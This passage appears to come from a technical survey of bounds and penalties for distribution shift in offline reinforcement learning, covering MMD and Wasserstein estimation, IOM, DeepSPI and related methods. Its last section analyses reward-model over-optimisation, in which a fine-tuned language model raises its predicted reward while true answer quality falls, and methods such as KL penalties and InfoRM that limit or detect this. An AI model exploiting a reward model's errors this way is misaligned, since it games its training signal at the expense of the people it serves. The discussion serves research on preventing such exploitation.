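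They show that MMD is the distance between two mean vectors in the kernel's function space. If $k(x,x)\le K$, each sample contributes a vector of length at most $\sqrt K$, and the mean of $n$ such vectors is on average within $\sqrt{K/n}$ of the true mean. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}-\mathrm{MMD}\right|\le2\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}.$$

The bound on the expected error of the estimated maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not depend on the dimension of the features. With a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 samples from each distribution, the expected error is at most 0.02. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on random fluctuations, there is a 95% chance that the true MMD is at most 0.055 above the estimate.

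This calculation assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run are correlated. In the worst case, the guaranteed error depends on the number of runs, not the number of steps. For a log of 200 runs with 200 steps each, the guaranteed error for the mean vector is then $1/\sqrt{200}\approx0.07$, rather than the $1/\sqrt{40{,}000}=0.005$ that 40,000 independent steps would give.

A dimension-free error also doesn't guarantee a useful estimate, because the MMD may shrink as the dimension grows. Sriperumbudur and colleagues consider two Gaussians with variance 2 whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate. From one dimension to ten, the total variation between them rises from 0.28 to 0.74, but the MMD with a kernel of width 1 falls from 0.29 to 0.02. This MMD is no larger than the upper bound on the expected error with 10,000 samples. Widening the kernel to $\sqrt{10}$ raises the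 MMD in ten dimensions to 0.33.

### The sampling error of Wasserstein-1

For features in a bounded convex region of dimension $d$, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the error of the estimated $W_1$ is at most of order

$$n^{-1/2}\ (d=1),\qquad n^{-1/2}\log n\ (d=2),\qquad n^{-1/d}\ (d>2).$$

According to the survey *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a 2012 paper by the same group also found that the MMD estimate converges faster and requires less computation. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, extended the analysis of $W_1$ to unbounded distributions and to some kinds of dependent data, including Markov chains.

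At $d=10$, halving the error takes about 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times as much for MMD. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, calculated explicit constants. If the features lie in a ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1, the expected distance between a sample and its own distribution is at most

$$\frac{5.73}{n^{1/10}}.$$

With 10,000 samples this limit is 2.28, which is uninformative because no two points in the ball are more than 1 apart. It falls below 0.1 only at about $4\times10^{17}$ samples.

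Fournier's constant may be several times too large, but the true error is also large. Balls of radius $r$ around $n$ points fill at most a fraction $n(2r)^{10}$ of the whole ball. With $n=10{,}000$ and $r=0.1$, this fraction is 0.1%, so if the features are uniform, 99.9% of the distribution is more than 0.1 away from every sampled point. Integrating this uncovered share over $r$ gives a distance of at least $0.45/n^{1/10}$ between the sample and the distribution. Two samples from the same distribution are, on average, at least this far apart too.

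| Samples from each distribution | Limit on the expected error of MMD, Gaussian kernel | Average estimate of $W_1$ when the true distance is zero, uniform features, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | at least 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.002 | at least 0.11 |
| 100 million | 0.0002 | at least 0.07 |

A developer comparing two identical policies would therefore estimate a shift of at least 0.18. With $B_\phi=5$, that would add at least 0.9 to the bound. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes nearly matching lower bounds on the error of any estimator, so a better estimator would not solve the problem in general.

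With learned features, the estimation error may shrink faster as samples are added than the number of feature entries suggests. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the rate depends on the dimension of the distribution itself. If 512-entry feature vectors lie on a three-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) applies this result to learned embeddings, and *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (2026) gives probability bounds that use a similar notion of dimension. But a developer usually has to estimate this dimension from the same data. The dimension can also depend on the scale. Features near a three-dimensional surface, with a little noise in every direction, look three-dimensional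 at large scales and 512-dimensional at small ones. *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) accordingly proves a lower limit on the error that holds only over a certain range of sample sizes.

### How the choice of kernel can miss a shift

*Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in $W^{-{\alpha}, p}$* (2025) suggests that a convergence rate that doesn't depend on dimension may require a distance that gives little weight to fine detail. MMD gives little weight to fine detail, which makes it easy to estimate but also means that a small MMD doesn't imply a small total variation.

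Some kernels miss much more than fine detail. Let $p_\phi=N(0,1)$ and $q_\phi=N(0,4)$, the earlier pair with equal means. The total variation is 0.32 and $W_1$ is 0.80, but MMD is zero with the linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$. This kernel is the one-dimensional version of the dot-product kernel that Lee and colleagues used. If the model's error is $|x|$, its average doubles from 0.80 to 1.60. No value of $B_\phi$ makes the bound valid with this kernel, because the kernel's test functions are all multiples of $x$, which excludes $|x|$.

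Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails. A Gaussian kernel detects all differences in principle, but the size of the MMD depends on the kernel's width. For $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,4)$, the MMD is 0.13 at a width of 0.1, 0.31 at a width of 1, and 0.02 at a width of 10.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give an example of what comparing means can miss. They trained a small language model to score well on a learned reward model, which stands in for human ratings, and compared those scores with a much larger reference model's scores for the same outputs. The gap between the average scores narrowed over repeated rounds of training, but in every round the MMD between the two sets of scores rose again once the policy had moved far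 from its starting point. This MMD measures the distance between two models' scores, so it is not itself an estimate of a policy's feature shift.

Two-sample tests check whether an estimated MMD is larger than chance would produce. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the points into two groups at random, and recomputes the MMD each time. If the original value exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. For a fixed kernel, this procedure limits the false alarm rate at any sample size, and the full method combines several kernels so that the user doesn't have to pick one. But failing to detect a difference does not put an upper limit on it. Gretton and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the distributions, no test is guaranteed to detect a difference at a fixed sample size.

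### Sliced and entropy-regularised estimates

Sliced Wasserstein distance is an approximation to $W_1$ that is easier to estimate from samples. It projects the features onto many random directions, computes $W_1$ along each line by sorting the points, and averages the results. Its sampling error falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ for well-behaved distributions, because each comparison is one-dimensional. But projection never increases the distance between two points, so the sliced distance is at most $W_1$. For example, if a policy moves every feature vector by one unit in the same direction in ten dimensions, $W_1$ is 1 and the sliced distance is 0.26. Using 0.26 in place of $W_1$ in the bound without increasing $B_\phi$ could give a false guarantee.

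Entropy regularisation instead adds a penalty that spreads out the transport plan, which allows the fast Sinkhorn algorithm to find it. *Feature Selection via Maximizing Distances between Class Conditional Distributions* (2024) notes that the resulting distance approaches the Wasserstein distance as the penalty's weight goes to zero. The spread-out plan is still a valid way of moving one sample onto the other, so its average travel distance is at least $W_1$ between the samples. Overestimating $W_1$ is safe for an upper bound but can make it loose. For example, suppose two identical distributions each put half their probability at 0 and half at 1. The true distance is zero, but the regularised plan moves mass an average distance of 0.27 when the penalty's weight is 1, and 0.00005 when it is 0.1. Reducing the weight removes this excess but brings back the high-dimensional sampling error of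 $W_1$.

### Estimates from a trained discriminator

Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that we can compute $W_1$ between two samples exactly by solving a linear program. The program assigns a value to each point so that no two values differ by more than the distance between their points. With 10,000 points in each sample, this constraint applies to about 200 million pairs.

A common alternative is to train a discriminator, a network $g$ that should give high values to one sample and low values to the other. The estimated distance is the difference between the averages of $g$ over the two samples. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that an integral probability metric is the best score, under a suitable loss, that any discriminator in the test-function class can achieve. Training a particular network covers only part of that class and may not find the best function even there. On fresh samples,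 the expected difference is therefore at most the true distance.

Suppose $x$ follows $N(0,1)$ under the old policy and $N(0,4)$ under the new one. The best 1-Lipschitz discriminator is $|x|$, which gives a distance of 0.80. If training instead finds $\max(|x|-1, 0)$, which is also 1-Lipschitz, the estimated distance is only 0.62. If the model's error is $|x|$, its average under the old policy is 0.80, so the supposed upper bound on its average under the new policy is $0.80+0.62=1.42$, while the actual average is 1.60.

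The estimate can also be too high, because the discriminator may memorise its training samples or a gradient penalty may allow slopes above 1. Evaluating the discriminator on fresh samples removes the first problem, and using a network that is 1-Lipschitz by design removes the second. Even with both changes, the search may not find the largest difference.

*Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) describes an earlier argument, based on the slow convergence of $W_1$, that image generators trained with this distance need exponentially many samples to generalise. Restricting the discriminator to a small network reduces the number of samples needed, but the bound then covers only errors that such a network can represent after scaling.

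### Training the representation on the same samples

The sampling errors above apply when $\phi$ is fixed before the samples are drawn. Training $\phi$ to make the estimated distance small will favour representations for which the estimate happens to be too low.

In the extreme case, the estimate is uninformative. Suppose the inputs have more dimensions than the two samples have points in total, and the points are linearly independent. Then some linear map sends the first logged input and the first policy input to 1, the second pair to 2, and so on. The two samples of features are identical, so every estimated distance is zero, even though the feature distributions may be far apart on new inputs.

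A valid bound must therefore hold for all the representations that training could have chosen. With $M$ candidates and a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD exceeds the estimate for any of them by at most

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.055 for one candidate and 0.10 for a million. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, for which the margin is about 94. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 1.42.

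Counting settings is crude, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove a general bound that instead uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the samples. Applying this bound to all functions of the form $g(\phi(x))$ covers every representation at once. The margin is small if the network is limited enough, but not if the network can fit random labels on the samples.

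A simpler solution is to train $\phi$ on one part of the data and estimate the distance on the rest. $\phi$ then doesn't depend on the held-out samples, so the margin of 0.055 applies if there are 10,000 of them from each distribution. If the developer retrains $\phi$ because the result was disappointing, the new $\phi$ is no longer independent of those samples.

### Which terms the data can certify

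We can use held-out logged data to bound the model's average error under $p$. If the error lies between 0 and 1 and we have 10,000 independent samples, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most about 0.012 above the sample average. We must be able to observe the error on each sample, as we can with the squared difference between a prediction and an outcome. We can't observe the total variation between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, which appears in the sequential bound, because a log with continuous states usually contains only one next state for each state-action pair.

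With a fixed $\phi$ and samples from both feature distributions, we can certify an upper bound on MMD. We can do the same for $W_1$ when the features are known to have few dimensions. We can't use the samples to certify that $\phi$ is one-to-one or that $\eta$ is small. Finding two different inputs with the same features would disprove that $\phi$ is one-to-one, but finding no such pair in a sample doesn't prove it.

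Samples also cannot certify the upper limit on $B_\phi$ that the bound needs. Even exact measurements of the error at logged inputs give only a lower limit, because the steepest slope between any two sampled points is at most the function's Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose the error is 0 for features below 4, rises linearly to 1 between 4 and 4.1, and stays at 1 above that. A log of 1,000 draws from $N(0,1)$ has a 97% chance of containing nothing above 4, in which case every measured slope would be zero. But the true constant is 10, and a policy whose features follow $N(4,1)$ would have an average error of 0.48.

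## Penalising a policy for moving the feature distribution

A developer searching for a better policy can subtract the error bound from the model's predicted return. This lowers the scores of policies that would move the features far from the logged data, where the prediction is least reliable.

### A lower bound on the return

The sequential bound limits the gap between the true per-step return $J$ and the modelled return $\hat J$ in both directions. The pessimistic direction gives

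$$J\ge\hat J-\mathbb{E}_p[f]-B_\phi\cdot\mathrm{IPM}_G(p_\phi,q_\phi).$$

Lee and colleagues derive this by rearranging their evaluation bound, and train a policy to maximise an approximation of the right-hand side. If the model is fixed, their term for the model's error on the data is the same for every policy, so only the modelled return and the distance affect how policies rank.

In the two-state example, the model predicted 0.62 for the logging policy and 0.69 for the policy that always chooses "go", so it ranked the worse policy higher. With total variation as the distance and the correct constant of 0.49, the lower bounds are 0.57 and 0.24. These equal the true returns, because this model overestimates the reward in both states.

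A developer who doesn't know the constant has to use an adjustable weight $\alpha$ and maximise $\hat J-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. The model wrongly ranks B above A, predicting 0.09 more reward in B. If $\alpha$ is below 0.09, the search exploits this error by moving as much probability to B as it can. If $\alpha$ is above 0.09, the search stays at the logging policy. The penalty can't correct the ranking, so no weight leads to the best policy, which never chooses "go" and earns 0.6.

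*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports similar sensitivity to the penalty weight when penalising unsafe behaviour in a simulated robot. A policy trained with a weight of 1 earned reward but far exceeded the safety limit, while one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. The paper's algorithm sets a limit on the unsafe behaviour and adjusts the weight automatically to meet it.

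We could limit the distance in the same way. If we cap total variation at 0.1 in the two-state example, the search can raise B's share of the time from 0.08 to at most 0.18, which would lower the true return by 0.04. The developer still has to choose the limit, but the worst outcome no longer changes abruptly with that choice.

### Changing the policy or changing the representation

Training can reduce the distance between $p_\phi$ and $q_\phi$ by changing the policy or the representation. Changing the policy moves $q$ itself, so the policy visits more familiar inputs. Changing the representation leaves $p$, $q$ and the policy's true return unchanged, and improves the bound only if the new features ignore differences that don't affect the error, as in the lamp example.

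Training the representation and the policy together can defeat the penalty. Suppose $\phi$ maps state A to 0 and state B to $c$, and the penalty is $W_1$ with a weight of 1. Moving a unit of probability from A to B then adds $c$ to the penalty and 0.09 to the modelled return. At $c=1$, the penalty keeps the policy close to the log. But training the representation can reduce $c$ to 0.05 without changing any prediction. Always choosing "go" then maximises the penalised return again, with a penalty of 0.04, although B is as unfamiliar as before.

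A developer can prevent this by freezing the representation while training the policy, and by fixing the scale of the features beforehand. Neither step helps if the frozen representation gives the same features to inputs that the new policy needs to distinguish.

### RepB-SDE's policy experiments

Lee and colleagues use one objective for the model and another for the policy. The model minimises its prediction loss plus $\alpha_M$ times the estimated distance, and the policy maximises

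$$\hat J-\alpha_\pi\cdot\hat D.$$

As in the evaluation method, the estimate $\hat D$ compares the log with the distribution that results when the new policy takes over for one action. Unlike in the evaluation experiments, the representation takes the action as an input, so the penalty can depend on the policy. The policy can reduce $\hat D$ by changing the actions it would take in logged states.

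They first train a model and a policy with both weights at zero. They then retrain the model to balance its features for that policy, and train the policy again with the penalty. Further rounds did not significantly improve the results, so they report results after one round.

They also keep a second penalty. They train seven copies of the model on resampled data and subtract from each predicted reward an amount that grows with the copies' disagreement. They suspect this extra pessimism helps because the distance is hard to estimate accurately.

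They tested the method on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, covering three simulated robots and four kinds of logged data. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a fully trained agent. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as that agent. "Medium-replay" data were logged while such a policy was being trained, and "medium-expert" data come from both the medium policy and the fully trained agent. The table averages the scores over the three robots.

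| Logged data | Model alone | With disagreement penalty | With balancing as well | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.9 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 18.3 |
| Medium | 15.8 | 43.7 | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| Medium-replay | 31.0 | 48.2 | 56.5 | 41.0 |
| Medium-expert | 34.2 | 61.1 | 75.6 | 91.5 |

Over five runs per dataset, balancing gave a higher mean score than the disagreement penalty alone on all 12 datasets, but on four of them the difference was smaller than its standard error. The disagreement penalty raised the average score across datasets from 24.5 to 43.1, and balancing raised it further to 51.2. The full method scored below the best of several model-free methods on seven datasets, though the best method was chosen separately for each dataset.

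These results don't isolate the effect of penalising the policy. The search over settings included $\alpha_\pi=0$, so some of the reported scores may come from a balanced model with no distance penalty on the policy. Lee and colleagues also searched 15 combinations of $\alpha_M$ and $\alpha_\pi$ after fixing the strength of the disagreement penalty. If they chose the combination with the best score on each dataset, part of the advantage would come from trying more settings.

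The benchmark has also become easier to do well on. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (Omura, Mukuta and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on later versions of the datasets. Imitating only the best tenth of the logged data now scores 93, 111 and 109 on the three medium-expert datasets, so these no longer distinguish the best methods well. The newer scores aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. For example, imitating all the data in the Walker2d robot's medium dataset scores 75 in the newer table and 8 in the older one.

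### Invariant objective models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2022) deliberately use the interaction between the policy and the representation in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*. They study problems with a single decision, such as choosing a robot's shape using a dataset of designs and their scores. The usual method fits a model to the scores and then adjusts a design to raise its predicted score. This tends to find designs whose scores the model overestimates.

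Their method, invariant objective models (IOM), trains the model and the designs together:

1. Take 128 designs from the dataset as a starting point.
2. Update the model to reduce its squared error on the dataset plus $\lambda$ times the distance between the features of the dataset and those of the current designs.
3. Move each design a small step in the direction that raises its predicted score.
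4. Repeat the last two steps.

If the new designs are far from the dataset, the representation can match the two feature distributions only by discarding the information that distinguishes the designs from the dataset. The predicted score is a function of the features, so when the distributions match, the new designs have the same average predicted score as the dataset. The search then gains little by pursuing unfamiliar designs.

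The two-state example shows the limits of this protection if we treat each state as a design and its reward as the score. If the representation merges A and B, the best prediction for both is the average logged reward, 0.57. The model no longer predicts a gain from moving to B, but it still overestimates B's true reward of 0.2. Conservative methods instead lower predictions for designs outside the dataset.

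#### What the propositions guarantee

Let $J(q)$ be the true average score of designs drawn from $q$, let $\hat J(q)$ be the predicted average, and let $D$ be the feature distance. In its detailed form, Proposition 3.2 states that, with high probability,

$$J(q)-\hat J(q)\ge J(p)-\hat J(p)-(2C+1)D-\varepsilon.$$

Here $C$ bounds the Lipschitz constants of the functions that map features to scores. The term $\varepsilon$ covers sampling error, the error of the best available model, and a constant that depends on the function classes. The proof separately bounds how much the average prediction and the average true score can change between $p$ and $q$.

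Proposition 3.3 applies the result to the designs that the method finds:

$$J(q)\ge J(p)+\bigl[\hat J(q)-\hat J(p)\bigr]-(2C+1)D-\varepsilon.$$

The proposition limits how much worse the new designs can be than the average design in the dataset, but it can't guarantee that they are better. Qi and colleagues' proof shows that the predicted gain, in square brackets, is at most $C\cdot D$, so the penalty is always larger than the gain and the right-hand side never exceeds $J(p)$. They nevertheless conclude that the new designs will compete well with the dataset if the predicted gain is positive and the distance is small.

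Any penalty of this kind has this problem. If the prediction changes by at most $L$ per unit of feature distance, the predicted gain is at most $L\cdot W_1$, while the penalty is $B_\phi\cdot W_1$. Certifying an improvement therefore requires $B_\phi<L$, so the developer must know that the error changes less steeply than the prediction. The developer can't establish this from the log for inputs that the log doesn't contain. Qi and colleagues also bound the prediction and the true score separately, so they lose any benefit from the two changing together.

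The proof has two other weaknesses. One step relies on the claim that an integral probability metric is an upper bound on total variation. This is false for $W_1$ and MMD, although with $W_1$ the step follows directly from the Lipschitz limit. Also, because the proof doesn't assume that the representation is one-to-one, the constant inside $\varepsilon$ has to cover the effect of lost information, and that constant doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

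#### The choice of distance and the results

In their experiments, Qi and colleagues measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence, which they estimate with a discriminator. They report that it worked better than MMD and the other measures they tried. Chi-squared isn't an integral probability metric, and a one-to-one representation leaves it unchanged. Training can therefore lower the true divergence only by merging inputs, although it can lower the estimate by making the discriminator less accurate. So the version that worked best relies on losing information, which the original bound rules out.

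The IOM paper reports results on four tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of problem. The tasks are to find a superconducting material with a high operating temperature, shapes for two four-legged robots (Ant and D'Kitty), and the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot. Each score is that of the best design in a proposed set, averaged over repeated trials.

| Method | Superconductor | Ant | D'Kitty | Hopper |
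|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the dataset | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary model, no penalty | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Conservative model (COMs) | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Smoothed model (RoMA) | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| IOM | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.44 |

IOM beat the best design in the dataset on every task, which the theory doesn't guarantee. It did much better than the ordinary model on Ant and Hopper, slightly better on D'Kitty, and no better on Superconductor. IOM had the best aggregate score across the four tasks, but it had the highest mean of all the methods tested only on Hopper. On Ant, for example, an evolutionary search had a higher mean of 1.21, though with a standard deviation of 0.73.

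For these results, Qi and colleagues chose one value of $\lambda$ for all tasks by checking the designs' true scores, as earlier work on the benchmark had done. A developer with only a fixed dataset can't do this, so they also propose a rule that uses no new scores:

1. Train with several values of $\lambda$, in their case seven.
2. Keep the runs in which the discriminator does little better than guessing. They kept about three.
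3. Among these, choose the run with the lowest prediction error on held-out data.

The second step selects for robustness to the shift, and the third rejects models that have lost too much information to predict well. Designs chosen with this rule scored somewhat lower than designs chosen using true scores, but the gap was smaller than with the other offline rules tested, including those for conservative models.

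However, held-out data reveal a loss of information only if the loss affects predictions on the dataset. A representation that merges familiar designs with bad unfamiliar ones can pass both checks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some new measurements may be unavoidable in real problems. They leave sequences of decisions to future work.

### Limiting how much the actions change

Many methods avoid learned features and limit how far the new policy's actions can depart from the log. To turn such a limit into a bound on the shift, we can use the inequality mentioned earlier, which relates differences in actions to differences in the states that follow. Achiam and colleagues prove it for the state occupancy distributions of two policies, $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\pi'}$:

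$$\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi'},d^{\pi})\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\bigl[\mathrm{TV}(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s))\bigr].$$

To see why, suppose each policy chooses one action in states drawn from $d^{\pi}$. The total variation between the resulting next-state distributions is at most the average total variation between the policies' action distributions. This difference appears one step later, so it has weight $\gamma$. It may then persist at every later step, which multiplies it by at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$.

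The inequality is symmetric in the two policies, so we can take the average over either policy's states. In the two-state example, the policies' actions differ by 0.99 in A and don't matter in B. The logging policy spends 92% of its time in A, which gives 8.2, as before. The new policy spends only 10% of its time there, which gives

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times0.1\times0.99=0.89.$$

The true shift is 0.82, so the second limit is nearly exact. But computing it requires the new policy's state distribution, which the log lacks.

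Achiam and colleagues use the inequality to bound the change in return without a model of the environment. Their lower bound is an estimated gain minus a constant times the average difference in actions. The constant depends on a function that approximates a policy's value. The constant is zero if that function is the new policy's true value function, so, like $B_\phi$, it measures an error we can't observe in advance.

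#### Ratio limits in Deep SPI

Delgrange and colleagues limit the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action. If $R$ is the largest ratio, a sequence of $t$ actions can be at most $R^t$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. Discounting gives step $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$, so the influence of distant steps shrinks only if $R\gamma<1$.

Their bound on the gap between the true and modelled returns, Theorem 2, contains no distance between feature distributions, because the ratio limit already controls the shift. Theorem 3 applies the bound to both policies. The true gain is at least the modelled gain minus

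$$\zeta=N\,\ell\left(\frac{1}{1/R-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $N$ is the average length of a run under the old policy and $\ell$ combines the model's reward and transition errors on the old policy's data.

If $\gamma=0.9$, no action becomes more than 5% more likely, runs last ten steps on average, and $\ell=0.01$, then $\zeta$ is 2.9. Returns here are discounted sums, so with rewards between 0 and 1 they can be as high as 10. A modelled gain below 2.9 therefore does not guarantee a real improvement. With runs of 100 steps, $\zeta$ would be 29, which is more than the maximum return, so the theorem would be uninformative.

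In the two-state example, the theorems don't apply to the policy that always chooses "go", because the ratio is 100 and the largest allowed is about 1.11. An agent could approach that policy over many updates, collecting new data each time. Even at the largest allowed ratio, the probability of "go" would take 38 updates to rise from 0.01 to above one half. With a fixed log, the developer can't collect the new data that each update requires.

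Theorem 4 shows that states with clearly different values are likely to keep different features when the model's errors are small and the policy changes little. Delgrange and colleagues tested this in a maze version of their four-state example, with two corridors whose ends require different actions. The standard algorithm PPO gave the two ends almost the same features and scored about 4.8, while their algorithm, DeepSPI, gave them distinct features and scored about 8.

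A strict ratio limit proved hard to enforce in practice, so DeepSPI uses PPO's softer method, which removes the incentive to exceed the limit. DeepSPI includes the model's errors in the same objective so that learning the representation doesn't push the policy past the limit. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI had higher aggregate scores than PPO and DeepMDP. A variant that trained the policy inside the learned model had a lower median score than the baselines. The model was therefore more useful for shaping the representation than for replacing the real game when training the policy.

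#### Wasserstein distances between actions

Omura and colleagues penalise the distance between the policy's actions and the logged actions in the same state. Unlike KL, this penalty depends on how far an action moves, so it penalises a slightly stronger motor command less than the opposite command. They use the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It isn't an integral probability metric, but it can be computed without a discriminator. A theorem by Brenier implies that the gradient of a convex function moves mass with the smallest possible average squared distance. They therefore train a network that is convex by design, use its gradient to turn logged actions into new ones, and average the squared changes.

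They also tested an integral probability metric, $W_1$ with a trained discriminator, as the penalty. On nine datasets of simulated movement, the version with the convex network averaged 79, slightly above the 77 of implicit Q-learning, the existing method that both versions build on. The version with the discriminator averaged only 53. Omura and colleagues attribute this poor result to unstable training and to the difficulty of controlling the discriminator's slope.

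The inequality of Achiam and colleagues limits the shift in states using the total variation between the two policies' actions, so a small Wasserstein distance between actions isn't enough to apply it. As the point-mass example showed, total variation can be 1 even when the actions are almost identical. To limit the shift using Wasserstein distance, we would also need to assume that similar actions lead to similar next states.

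#### Penalties for a mismatch between environments

*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch* (Lyu, Bai et al., 2024) uses features to penalise a different shift, the difference in how states change between two environments. It trains a policy mostly in one environment, such as a simulator, for use in the other. An encoder trained only in the second environment predicts the features of the next state. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward for each simulator transition, so the policy learns to avoid behaviour that the simulator models inaccurately.

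Their theory assumes a one-to-one representation and bounds the difference in return between the environments using KL divergences and a fixed term for differences in entropy. The coefficient is

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is about 14,000 at $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$. They define the return as an average reward per step, so the true difference can't exceed 2. The practical penalty is a prediction error for individual transitions, not a distance between distributions. Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *DADiff*, address the same problem with diffusion models, which generate the next state in many small steps. They bound the difference in return by how far these steps diverge between the two environments.

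### Language models trained on a learned reward

Developers often fine-tune a language model using a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The language model is the policy, and its answers are the actions. As the policy learns to score highly, it may produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The predicted reward can then keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

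This setting is simpler than offline control because prompts don't depend on the policy, so we can treat a whole answer as one decision. Developers can also sample from $q$ by generating answers, without running anything in the physical world. They still don't know how the reward model's error changes as answers become less like its training data.

The standard objective subtracts a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]-\beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

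Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, and $p$ is the model's distribution of answers before fine-tuning, which may differ from the distribution of the reward model's training data. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's probability under $p$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$.

Suppose a feature $z$ follows $N(0,1)$ before fine-tuning, and the reward model predicts a reward of $z$. The true reward also equals $z$ up to 2, but beyond that it falls as $4-z$. The feature might measure detail, which readers like until an answer becomes too long. Under the policy that maximises predicted reward minus the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, $z$ follows $N(1/\beta,1)$.

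| $\beta$ | KL | $W_1$ | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 0.33 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 4 | −0.02 |

The true reward is highest at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.25$, fine-tuning has not improved the true reward, although the predicted reward has doubled. Choosing $\beta$ well requires knowing where the reward model starts to fail.

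A $W_1$ penalty grows in proportion to the shift, while KL grows with its square. If the penalty's weight is below 1, the predicted reward always grows faster than the penalty and the search never stops. If the weight is above 1, the policy doesn't move. A guaranteed lower bound needs a weight of 2, because the error grows by 2 per unit of $z$ beyond 2. That weight rules out every change, including the one that raises the true reward to 1.20. A $W_1$ limit of 2 would allow that change, but the developer would have to know where to set the limit.

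#### Penalties on the reward model's features

A penalty on whole answers can be much stricter than one on features. If we generate 64 answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, the total variation distance between kept and ordinary answers is 0.92, assuming no ties. Their KL divergence is 3.2, from which Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.26 on the total variation, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. Yet the original model wrote every kept answer, and the features of these answers may be ordinary. Rewording answers can also increase KL without changing their meaning. A feature distance could be unaffected by such differences.

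In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which encourages the network to discard details that don't help predict human preferences. They find that over-optimised answers tend to be outliers in the remaining features, and propose an index of this separation as a warning sign. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) turns this idea into a penalty based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer's features lie from the average for the original model's answers, adjusted for the features' spread and correlations.

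This penalty resembles an integral probability metric, but it averages one fixed function of the features, whereas an integral probability metric uses the function that best separates the two distributions. If we rescale the features to have unit variance and no correlations, the Mahalanobis distance is 1-Lipschitz, so any rise in its average is at most $W_1$ in those units. The penalty can miss a large shift, such as a move from one side of the original distribution to the other at the same distance from the centre. The MMD that Wolf and colleagues computed is an integral probability metric, but it compares reward scores instead of features.

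Features from the reward model have one advantage for detecting over-optimisation, which is that the predicted reward is a function of them, so its average can't rise unless their distribution changes. But the true quality can fall without any change in this distribution if the policy produces worse answers that the reward model can't distinguish from good ones. An information bottleneck may make this more likely, because it discards details that didn't matter for the answers people compared but may matter for the new ones.
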